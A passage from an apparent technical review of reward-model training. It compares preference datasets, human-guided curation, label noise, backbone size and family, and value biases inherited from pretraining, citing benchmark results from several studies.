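The datasets differ more in what models learn from them than their average scores suggest. Training on Chatbot Arena votes produced the best score on PPE Preference, which consists of votes from the same website, but only 58.4 on RM-Bench, where style is meant to be irrelevant. Infinity-Preference came first on RewardBench but fourteenth on average among the single datasets. OffsetBias had a large effect on Chat Hard when Park and colleagues added it to other data, but it is one of the worst datasets on its own.

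The Skywork 80K component datasets in the table all average 67.0 or less. The Llama model trained on the first release of Skywork 80K averages 70.1, higher than any single dataset. A mixture of narrow datasets can evidently do better than its components, although the comparison is rough because that model came from a different training run.

The comparison is also loose because Liu and colleagues do not name the backbone used for the 39 datasets, saying only that they trained these models in the same way as their own. They plausibly used an 8-billion-parameter model, since the RewardBench score for Preference 700K, 85.6, is close to the 86.9 they obtained in 2024 with Llama 8B. But without confirmation, the gap between 69.4 and the curated mixture's 85.8 may partly reflect a difference in backbone rather than curation.

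Dataset size also complicates comparisons within the table. Liu and colleagues' development runs made one pass over the data with 256 pairs per update, so OffsetBias gives about 33 updates and Preference 700K about 2,700. Some of the small datasets may have scored badly because the model received too few updates to learn much from them.

### Growth with and without curation

A better-controlled experiment follows the same pool of pairs through the eight rounds of Stage 1. After each round, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on everything collected so far, in several versions:

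| After round | Uncurated | Filtered | Filtered and relabelled | Filtered, no human guidance | Filtered and relabelled, no human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 6 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

RewardBench 2 did not exist when they ran this study, so the scores average the other six benchmarks, including the original RewardBench.

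The filtered version contains only the pairs whose original labels passed the check. It has fewer pairs than the uncurated version but scores 6.8 points higher after eight rounds. The relabelled version adds the failed pairs back with their labels swapped. Its prompts and answers are nearly the same as the uncurated version's, and the main difference is which answer is labelled as better. Changing those labels raises the score by 10.8 points. The 2024 experiments had no comparison like this.

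With good labels, accuracy kept rising as the data grew from about 80,000 pairs to about a million, so small size was not what made Skywork 80K effective. With the original labels, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, and Liu and colleagues report that a further 12 million uncurated pairs left the model no better than one trained on the seed data.

Adding more curated pairs brings diminishing returns. The final model, trained on 26 million pairs, averages 86.1 on the same six benchmarks. If the growth experiment used the same 8-billion-parameter backbone, the first million filtered pairs added 8 points and the next 25 million added about 7.

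Liu and colleagues also point out that 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open model, which averages about 73 on these benchmarks. The model reached that point 1.8% of the way through a single training run on an early, 16-million-pair version of the dataset. Producing only those 290,000 pairs would have cost more than 1.8% as much as producing all 16 million, because they required the same annotators, gold labels and filters. Even so, the result suggests that most users would not need the full 26 million.

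### Who has to do the curating

The last two columns of the growth table come from a run in which language models and a reward model filtered the pairs without human examples to guide them. Its score ended near 74, five points below the guided version and more than eight below the guided version with relabelling. Relabelling helped only when humans had guided the judgements; otherwise it lowered the score in six of the eight rounds, as one would expect if many of the swapped labels had been correct.

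This run still used the pairs that the full pipeline had selected based on the model's errors on human-labelled data. People did not label these pairs, but human labels still influenced which ones were chosen.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the first round separately. Adding pairs filtered only by language models raised the score by 0.1 points, which they acknowledge may be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the language models similar gold examples added another 0.9 points.

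They then varied how much help the human annotators had:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seed model | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Annotators also see the descriptions written by language models | 72.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

The annotators labelled a different subset of pairs under each condition, to keep them from remembering earlier decisions. Before the annotation, reward models trained on these subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is smaller than that, so on this evidence people working alone did no better than language models working alone. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much larger. It probably includes the effect of the guided language models, since the rest of the pipeline stayed in place and the earlier gains of 2.3 and 0.9 points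 also add up to 3.2.

Agreement with the gold labels follows a similar pattern. Language models alone matched 75% of the gold labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones, while people without chatbots matched 81% and 76%. Language models guided by retrieved human examples matched 93% and 84%. These percentages somewhat favour the combined method, because people with chatbot help produced the gold labels.

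Other groups have also found that a few human labels help a lot if people label the right pairs. In *RLTHF* (2025), language models labelled two older preference datasets and people corrected selected cases. The accuracy was comparable to full human labelling, with 6–7% of the usual human annotation. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained a router that sends each pair to either a person or a language model, and also obtained better labels.

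### Abilities passed on through the labels

The gain of more than 15 points over the 2024 model comes from the data, in the sense that the backbone, head and loss did not change. But the labels came partly from much larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the early rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 with web search in the final stage. Training a small model on a large model's judgements, called distillation, is a known way to transfer ability. When an 8-billion-parameter model overtakes a 70-billion-parameter one this way, its accuracy in effect depends partly on backbones larger than its own.

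Liu and colleagues tested how well the labelling models judge by themselves, pooling the votes of all of them on the seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Pooled language models | Llama-3.1-8B, 26M pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, 40M variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.9 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | 75.7 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 89.6 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
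| RMB | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 89.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 87.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

The main 8-billion-parameter model matches its labellers on average. It falls 6 to 8 points behind them on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where a judge often has to solve a hard problem to find the right answer, and is slightly ahead on everything else. Distillation would produce roughly this pattern, since the small model has learned which answers its labellers prefer but cannot do all of the reasoning behind those preferences. Liu and colleagues describe the result as "distilling knowledge from LLMs into a trained reward model".

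Distillation alone does not explain why the score stalled near 74 in the run without human guidance, since language models supplied labels there too. Human verdicts evidently added something the language models lacked, but how much they would add today is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may have done poorly on their own because the judges used were limited, and they could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on millions of pairs. A judge ensemble that averages 86.0 on the benchmarks might curate better without human help than the early labellers did.

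In the condition closest to a test without language-model help, annotators saw only the conversation and the answers, and the gain was 0.4 points. Most of the benefit of human curation in that round therefore depended on tools, mainly other language models. A more direct test would repeat the whole pipeline with labelling models no stronger than the 8-billion-parameter backbone. The result would show whether the large gains came from distillation, in which case they would disappear, or from better selection and human judgement.

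Outside researchers cannot run this test on the original data. The project's README links to eight models but no dataset, and readers who asked for the pairs on the Hugging Face page where Liu and colleagues announced the paper received no visible reply. The work was accepted as a poster at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, but no independent reproduction appears to have been published. Anyone can download the models and check their benchmark scores, but only one group has been able to run the experiments behind the explanation for those scores.

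### Which preferences improve with more data

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the idea that uncurated data does not scale. In *WorldPM*, they trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net upvotes as the chosen one, and no annotator or language model checked the labels.

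They chose the source carefully. In a preliminary test, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter backbone on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora, a difference of 15 points from the choice of forum. Training on only the mathematics section of StackExchange gave 83.3, so a narrow subject did little harm.

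What the models gained from more StackExchange data depended on the kind of test:

- On adversarial tests, where the rejected answer looks good but is wrong or off-topic, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective tests with verifiable answers, larger models improved on more of the benchmarks, while smaller ones showed limited improvement or none.
- On subjective tests, which measure agreement with the tastes of people or an AI judge, there was no clear trend at any size.

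The adversarial tests include the OffsetBias pairs and LLMBar, which is the main source of Chat Hard. Park and colleagues showed that a few thousand purpose-built pairs raise accuracy on such questions, and Wang and colleagues found that millions of ordinary votes also help. This makes it less likely that models do well on these tests only because they trained on the same trick.

Wang and colleagues think the flat subjective results are partly due to the tests. Style had less influence on their models' scores as training went on, whereas some of the subjective tests favor longer or richer answers. Yet Liu and colleagues' curated pairs raised the score on PPE Preference, a subjective benchmark, from 62.2 to 77.3 with the same backbone. Subjective agreement can therefore improve substantially if the new labels reflect the tastes being measured. Forum votes on technical answers may contain little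 information about what chatbot users like.

Developers can also train a model on a large, rough set of forum data first and then on a smaller, more carefully curated one. Wang and colleagues tested this second step with human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Starting from a WorldPM model improved results on many tests, and the benefit was largest when the second dataset was small.

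### Random errors and systematic ones

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) helps explain why imperfect labels stop progress in some cases but not in others. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels for smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the total grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The same formula described the gains at all three model sizes, and it still fitted when the researchers added noise to the labels.

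The Bradley-Terry model shows why random noise need not be fatal. Suppose a careful judge would prefer answer A with probability P, and a fraction q of all labels are swapped at random. The label then favours A with probability

(1 − q)P + q(1 − P)

With P at 0.8 and q at 0.3, this is 0.62. The preference looks weaker than it is but still favours the same answer, so a reward model can learn the correct order from enough pairs. A labeller that always favours the longer answer makes the same mistake on every similar pair, so a model trained on more of its labels learns that mistake more thoroughly.

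Language models labelled much of the public data in SynPref-40M, and they share habits that could make their labelling errors systematic. Such errors are a likely reason why millions of additional pairs helped so little, although Liu and colleagues did not test this directly. In early experiments they noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text format, but they call this finding under-studied.

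Adjusting the loss for random label errors can recover some accuracy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) compares several such corrections after deliberately swapping training labels. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss explained 39.5% of the variation in UltraFeedback's ratings, compared with 42.4% for one trained with an existing correction called CCR. On a safety dataset, CCR raised the figure from 64.2% to 70.7%. However, these corrections need a reasonable estimate of how the errors arise, which developers lack for a pool of 40 datasets with different labellers.

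Another option is to keep every pair and learn how much each should count. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the initial weights on a model's uncertainty about each pair, then adjusts them to improve accuracy on a validation set. With 50,000 pairs, its 12-billion-parameter reward model reached 90.5% on RewardBench. That matches models trained on far more data but falls short of the 92.5% reached by the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on Skywork 80K, so weighting is not yet a proven substitute for selection.

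For code, developers can avoid much of the labelling problem by running the answers. *CodeScaler* (2026) starts from 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. A program that passes every test becomes the chosen answer, and one that fails any test becomes the rejected one. The tests also need curation, because a weak set lets faulty programs through, which produces wrong labels. The researchers also added correct-looking programs written for a different problem as rejected answers, much as Park and colleagues had done with off-topic text.

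## Backbone size and family with the training data held fixed

Unlike the curation experiments, which kept the backbone fixed, other studies have trained different backbones on the same preference pairs. The leaderboard provides little evidence about the backbone's effect because its top entries have mostly used the same few backbones. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 had a backbone from Meta's Llama 3 series. They then trained 40 different backbones.

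### Forty backbones on one small dataset

The 40 backbones are chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters from ten publishers. Ahrabian and colleagues trained each one in two ways on HelpSteer2, the dataset of about 10,000 prompts with careful human ratings.

The regression version has a head with five outputs and learns to predict the five ratings, as in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Ahrabian and colleagues used HelpSteer2's validation set to choose the weights that combine the five outputs into one score, so the weights give no unfair advantage on RewardBench.

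The other version has one output and is trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which needs preference pairs instead of ratings. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare the two HelpSteer2 answers to each prompt directly, which gave about 7,100 usable pairs.

Ahrabian and colleagues tried ten learning rates for every backbone and method, so a backbone did not lose merely because one common setting suited it badly. They sorted the backbones into three size groups and compared the best in each group with the Llama 3 model that most developers would have picked:

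| Size group | Method | Llama 3 model | Best in the group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Regression | Llama-3.2-1B: 67.8 | Qwen2.5-1.5B: 78.6 | +10.8 |
| Under 3B | Bradley-Terry | Llama-3.2-1B: 55.6 | Gemma-2-2B: 69.9 | +14.3 |
| 3B to 6B | Regression | Llama-3.2-3B: 77.7 | Qwen2.5-3B: 80.8 | +3.1 |
| 3B to 6B | Bradley-Terry | Llama-3.2-3B: 56.9 | Qwen2.5-3B: 70.5 | +13.6 |
| 6B and over | Regression | Llama-3.1-8B: 83.2 | Gemma-2-9B: 88.1 | +4.9 |
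| 6B and over | Bradley-Terry | Llama-3.1-8B: 68.7 | Qwen2.5-7B: 76.1 | +7.4 |

Ahrabian and colleagues report gains of 3 to 14 percentage points on RewardBench. The winning models all come from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The largest gain is partly an effect of size, since the Gemma model has about twice as many parameters as the Llama model it is compared with.

The Bradley-Terry scores are suspiciously low. Falcon3-7B got 50.6% of the Chat pairs right with this loss, no better than guessing, but 96.6% with regression. Liu and colleagues trained an unnamed backbone on HelpSteer2 alone with the Bradley-Terry loss, and it scored 83.7 on RewardBench, 15 points above the Llama-3.1-8B result here. Ahrabian and colleagues mention overfitting and instability in the Bradley-Terry runs reported here, so the regression scores are better for comparing the backbones.

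With regression, the generation of a backbone matters about as much as its size. Among Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen1.5 scores 75.2, Qwen2 scores 81.0 and Qwen2.5 scores 86.5. Increasing the size of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters adds 7.9 points, less than the 11.3-point gap between the oldest and newest 7-billion-parameter models. However, Llama-3.1-8B scores 1.1 points below its predecessor, Llama-3-8B.

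The amount of pretraining text does not explain the ranking either. Google trained Gemma-2-9B, the best of the 40, on 8 trillion tokens, fewer than half as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-7B.

A better backbone and better data help most in different categories. When Liu and colleagues replaced Preference 700K with Skywork 80K in 2024, nearly all of the gain came from Chat Hard. When Ahrabian and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B, about half of the gain came from Reasoning, which rose from 84.7 to 94.3, and less than a third came from Chat Hard, which rose from 68.2 to 74.1.

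Because training 40 reward models is expensive, Ahrabian and colleagues also tried to predict which backbones would do well. Many standard language-model benchmarks correlate strongly (0.8 or more) with the final reward-model score. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using questions written to fool language models. But a benchmark that correlates well across all 40 models can still be poor at picking the top five.

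A formula that combines two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters identified, on average, about 18% more of the true top five to ten models than the best single benchmark did. But Ahrabian and colleagues fitted the final formula to all 40 models before checking its ranking, so it would probably do less well on new models.

### How much post-training the backbone needs

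Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into a chatbot in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers. DPO then trains it on preference pairs, and some developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Ai2 published the version of Tulu 3 that each stage produced, so researchers can use any of them as a reward model's backbone.

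Ahrabian and colleagues did so with the HelpSteer2 ratings. Malik and colleagues did the same with far more data, combining Skywork 80K with the 270,000 pairs of the Tulu preference mixture, which GPT-4o had labelled. All the backbones below descend from the same pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Backbone | RewardBench, HelpSteer2 ratings | RewardBench 2, Tulu mixture and Skywork 80K |
|---|---|---|
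| Pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Hermes 3 (SFT and DPO) | 81.1 | – |
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both studies find that a pretrained model without SFT is a poor starting point. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, SFT raised Safety from 64.7 to 84.9 and Chat Hard from 53.7 to 70.8. With so few training examples, a backbone that has already learned what a refusal or a good answer looks like has a large advantage. The gain from SFT is smaller in the experiment with 350,000 pairs, which may be because the preference data taught some of the same things or because the benchmarks differ.

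The studies disagree about the later training stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the score by 4 points in total. Reasoning fell the most, which is odd because the last stage was meant to improve mathematics. They suggest that alignment training may slightly damage other abilities. Malik and colleagues found no overall loss. Safety fell after SFT, from 89.8 to 86.4, while Factuality and Math rose.

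The evidence for harm is therefore weak, especially since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went through several stages of post-training, ranks first in one study and close to first in the other. Developers can safely start from a finished chat model, although the choice of model still matters.

Post-training can make up for a large difference in size. Wang and colleagues found in early trials that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct made a better reward model than either the pretrained Llama-3.1-70B or Nemotron-4-340B. Their 70-billion-parameter model scores 92.4 when trained to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which was trained on the same ratings but started from a pretrained model almost five times as large, scores 92.0.

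### Seven backbones and two preference mixtures

Malik and colleagues also varied the data, training reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss on the Tulu mixture, Skywork 80K, or both. The table gives the average RewardBench 2 score and the Math domain score for each combination they report.

| Backbone | Average: Tulu | Average: Skywork | Average: both | Math: Tulu | Math: Skywork | Math: both |
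|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Tulu 8B, DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 57.9 | 62.8 |
| Tulu 8B, final | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Tulu 70B, SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 | 65.6 | – | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | – | – | 76.1 | – | – | 69.9 |

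Each row shows the best result over several training settings and random starts. Malik and colleagues did most of their tuning on the Tulu 8B SFT backbone and ran only selected settings at 70 billion parameters. The best result for the larger backbones therefore comes from fewer runs, so the table may understate their advantage.

With the combined data, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for Tulu SFT. The choice of backbone among models of similar size matters as much. On the same data, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models range from 68.2 to 73.3, and both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct score higher than the Tulu 70B model.

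Combining the mixtures improved every backbone's average over the better single mixture, by 1.5 points for Tulu 8B SFT and by 8.8 for Qwen. This difference in gains changes which backbone looks best. Qwen trails Llama 8B by about 6 points with either mixture alone but leads by half a point with both.

Much of Qwen's jump comes from Ties, where its score rises from 56.0 with Skywork 80K to 87.6 with both mixtures. The reversal may therefore reflect this small domain more than Qwen's general performance.

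For some abilities, the data matter much more than the backbone. The five smaller backbones score 69 to 75 on Factuality after training on the Tulu mixture, but 60 to 63 after training on Skywork 80K. On Focus, which tests whether a model rejects off-topic answers, they score 71 to 76 with the Tulu mixture and 83 to 94 with Skywork 80K. A larger backbone does not make up for the missing data, as Tulu 70B trained on the Tulu mixture scores 63.2 on Focus, lower than any of the smaller models.

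Accuracy on mathematics depends more on the backbone. Malik and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-7B beats even the 70-billion-parameter models, and they link this to Qwen's strength in mathematics as a chatbot. This holds with the combined data, but Qwen leads Llama 70B by only 1.7 points, or about three of the 183 prompts. With the Tulu mixture alone, Tulu 70B is 1.1 points ahead of Qwen. A safer conclusion is that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges mathematics about as well as Llama models ten times its size.

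Another dataset supports that conclusion. Of the reward models Liu and colleagues trained on their 26 million curated pairs, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 71.6 on the same Math domain, while Llama-3.2-1B scores 59.6. The advantage disappears at 8 billion parameters, where Llama scores 77.6 and Qwen3 77.0.

### The same 26 million pairs on twelve backbones

Liu and colleagues used these curated pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss and a single-output head for seven main models, and later tested five more backbones from the Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. The seven-benchmark averages are:

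| Approximate size | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B to 1B | Qwen3-0.6B: 70.9 | Llama-3.2-1B: 72.3 | Gemma-3-1B: 76.3 |
| 2B | Qwen3-1.7B: 75.2 | – | Gemma-2-2B: 74.0 |
| 3B to 4B | Qwen3-4B: 77.8 | Llama-3.2-3B: 77.1 | Gemma-3-4B: 77.1 |
| 7B to 9B | Qwen3-8B: 79.3 | Llama-3.1-8B: 85.8 | Gemma-2-9B: 82.8 |
| 7B, older generation | Qwen2.5-7B: 75.4 | – | – |

Larger models score higher within every family, but the gains shrink with size for Qwen3. Each doubling of parameters adds about 2.9 points between 0.6 and 1.7 billion, 2.1 points between 1.7 and 4 billion, and 1.5 points between 4 and 8 billion.

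The extra parameters help most when a response's style favours the wrong answer, as on RM-Bench's Hard level. On the Easy level, style favours the correct answer. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, the Hard score rises from 54.8 to 70.1, while the Easy score rises only from 90.3 to 91.9.

Good data can outweigh a large difference in model size. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averages 75.2, above the 73.8 of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open model. It still scores below the larger model on both versions of RewardBench.

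With the training data held fixed, the average still ranges from 75.4 to 85.8 among backbones with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama scores highest, which is surprising because Ahrabian and colleagues found it behind both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B after training on HelpSteer2. Different benchmarks do not explain the change, since on the original RewardBench, Llama trails Qwen2.5-7B by 3.3 points with HelpSteer2 ratings and leads it by 4.7 with the curated pairs.

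The Gemma and Qwen2.5 scores may not have been evaluated in exactly the same way as the main results. In the same table, Liu and colleagues list two published reward models whose scores differ from those in their main results, by as much as nine points on one benchmark. This problem does not affect the 6.5-point gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, since both scores come from the main results.

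### Whether the data filter favoured Llama

Reward models helped find and filter the curated pairs, so the pairs may suit some backbones better than others. Liu and colleagues do not name the backbone of these models when they describe the pipeline. Llama-3.1-8B is a plausible guess, since they used it for the early training run on 16 million pairs.

If the guess is right, the data could have favored Llama in two ways. The search for pairs similar to those the current model got wrong would have added examples that target Llama's particular weaknesses. The filter would also have removed pairs whose labels conflicted with a Llama-based model's predictions, leaving data that another Llama-based model can fit more easily.

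The smaller Llama models are evidence against a general advantage for the family. Llama-3.2-3B averages 77.1, no better than the Qwen and Gemma models of similar size, while Llama-3.1-8B averages 8.7 points higher. Examples chosen based on the 8B model's errors could still have helped that model in particular.

Gemma-2-9B reaches 82.8, so a backbone from another family can do well on the same pairs. Llama's lead over Qwen3-8B includes 8.3 points on PPE Correctness, where answers are objectively right or wrong. If the filter only made the data reflect Llama's preferences, it would be unlikely to help much on that benchmark.

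Llama also led Qwen2.5 by 5.7 points when Malik and colleagues trained both on the Tulu mixture, whose labels came from GPT-4o. Llama can therefore outperform Qwen without a Llama-based filter, but it is unknown how much of the gap in the newer series comes from the filter. Repeating the selection with a Qwen or Gemma model and retraining all the backbones would show how much the filter contributes, but the dataset is not public.

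### When a larger backbone helps most

The value of a larger backbone also depends on the data. On RewardBench, the difference between HelpSteer2 and Skywork 80K is striking:

| Training data and method | Smaller backbone | Larger backbone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry | Llama-3.1-8B: 68.7 | Llama-3.1-70B: 91.5 | +22.8 |
| HelpSteer2, regression | Llama-3.1-8B: 83.2 | Llama-3.1-70B: 92.4 | +9.2 |
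| Skywork 80K v0.1, Bradley-Terry | Llama-3.1-8B: 92.5 | Gemma-2-27B: 93.8 | +1.3 |
| Skywork 80K v0.2, Bradley-Terry | Llama-3.1-8B: 93.1 | Gemma-2-27B: 94.3 | +1.2 |

The first row exaggerates the effect because its 8-billion-parameter score comes from the unstable runs of Ahrabian and colleagues. If the 83.7 that Liu and colleagues obtained from HelpSteer2 is typical of a model that size, the gain with the Bradley-Terry loss is about 8 points, close to the gain with regression. The 70-billion-parameter scores come from Wang and colleagues, who later combined both methods in their top-ranked Nemotron-70B model.

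The comparison is still uneven because the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters is about three doublings, while the step from 8 to 27 billion is less than two and changes the model family. A model that already scores 92.5 also has less room to improve.

The percentage drop in error rate per doubling of backbone size roughly adjusts for these differences. On HelpSteer2 with regression, the error rate falls from 16.8% to 7.6%, or by about 23% per doubling. On Skywork 80K v0.1 it falls from 7.5% to 6.2%, or by about 10% per doubling. The larger backbone still helps more on HelpSteer2, but by a factor of two rather than seven.

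Chat Hard accounts for almost half of the HelpSteer2 gain. With regression, Llama-3.1-8B scores 68.2 on Chat Hard and Llama-3.1-70B scores 85.5. Training on Skywork 80K, which includes the OffsetBias pairs, raises the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 87.3. A large backbone apparently needs fewer such pairs to learn to reject a wrong answer that looks good.

A larger backbone does not always make up for a weak dataset. On Preference 700K, replacing Llama 8B with Gemma 27B added only 1.2 points, although the smaller model had plenty of room to improve. One possible reason a larger backbone helped more on HelpSteer2 is that HelpSteer2 is small but clean, so the backbone has to supply what the data leave out. When a large dataset has misleading labels, a large backbone can learn the same mistakes as a small one.

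The choice of backbone still matters with better data. The best and worst 7- to 9-billion-parameter backbones trained on the same 26 million curated pairs differ by only 4.7 points on RewardBench, but by more than ten on the seven-benchmark average. RewardBench is too easy for these models to show the full difference.

### Preferences that come with the backbone

Backbones also influence which answers a reward model scores higher when no answer is objectively better. To test this, Malik and colleagues had each reward model rank eight chatbots' answers to each of 977 prompts, then compared the ranks that different reward models gave to the same chatbot.

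Reward models tended to rank answers from their own backbone, or from a closely related model, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the models by training data. They therefore drew the answers in RewardBench 2 from many chatbots, because a benchmark whose correct answers all came from Llama would favour reward models with a Llama backbone.

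*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) follows up an odd result from an earlier study. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

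To find such preferences, Christian and colleagues had ten leading Llama- and Gemma-based models from RewardBench score every token in their vocabularies as a possible answer to a question. They used 54 variations of the question, half asking for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something bad, such as the worst thing ever.

They then looked up where the models ranked words from two published word lists. One list contains 263 words for agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "capability") or communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just a general preference for certain words.

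The differences were medium-sized, with group averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). They also appeared at the top of the ranking, which matters most when a developer trains a chatbot to earn high scores. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five for communion and none for agency in Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 for communion and 2.3 for agency in Llama-based models.

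The results for the other list, 2,040 words related to moral concerns, are less clear. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care showed the expected reversal for negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. This pattern looks more like a preference for the words themselves than a difference in values.

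The ten models differed in more than their backbones, so Christian and colleagues also looked for the pattern before any reward training. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to the agency and communion words as answers. Both the chat versions and the versions with only pretraining showed the same difference between the families.

They also compared the language models using the mathematics of RLHF. In theory, training a chatbot with a reward model multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. Working backwards, the difference between two models' log probabilities for an answer can be treated as the reward that would turn one model into the other. The raw difference is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average probability:

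score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. A token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 gets a score of about 0.21. A token with probabilities of a billionth and a millionth has a log difference ten times as large, but a score of almost zero.

For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest of all the tokens and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of seven Llama 3 and three Gemma 2 chat models. The gap generally grew with model size, so a larger backbone is unlikely to remove it.

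Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. They used Skywork 80K v0.2 and a second dataset that shares no pairs with it, and varied the amount of data to see whether enough training would remove the inherited preference. The abstract of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* calls the effect "surprisingly durable".

One-word answers are a narrow test, so a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" may score a full page of advice no differently from a model with the opposite ranking. Christian and colleagues expect the bias to carry over to chatbots trained with these models, but the token rankings alone do not show how strongly. The usual benchmarks would probably miss this bias because most of their questions have an agreed better answer. Even the Ties questions in RewardBench 2, which have several correct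 answers, have little to do with values.

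## Specialised heads and written judgements

Most of the reward models compared so far use a single linear layer to turn the backbone's internal state into a score. Some high-ranking entries on RewardBench use a more elaborate head. Other developers remove the head and have the language model write a verdict.

### Attribute scores and a gating network

ArmoRM was the early RewardBench leader, and its scores supplied most of the labels in Skywork 80K. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started from FsfairX, the Llama-3-8B reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They froze its backbone and replaced its head with two new parts.

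The first part is a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings of an answer, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, verbosity and the readability of code. If f(x, y) is the internal state at the last token of prompt x and answer y, the predicted rating number i is

rᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y)

Training chooses the weights wᵢ that minimise the squared difference from the ratings in eight datasets. Most of the ratings tend to rise with length, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one:

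rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

The multiplier λᵢ is whatever value removes the correlation between the adjusted rating and verbosity on UltraFeedback.

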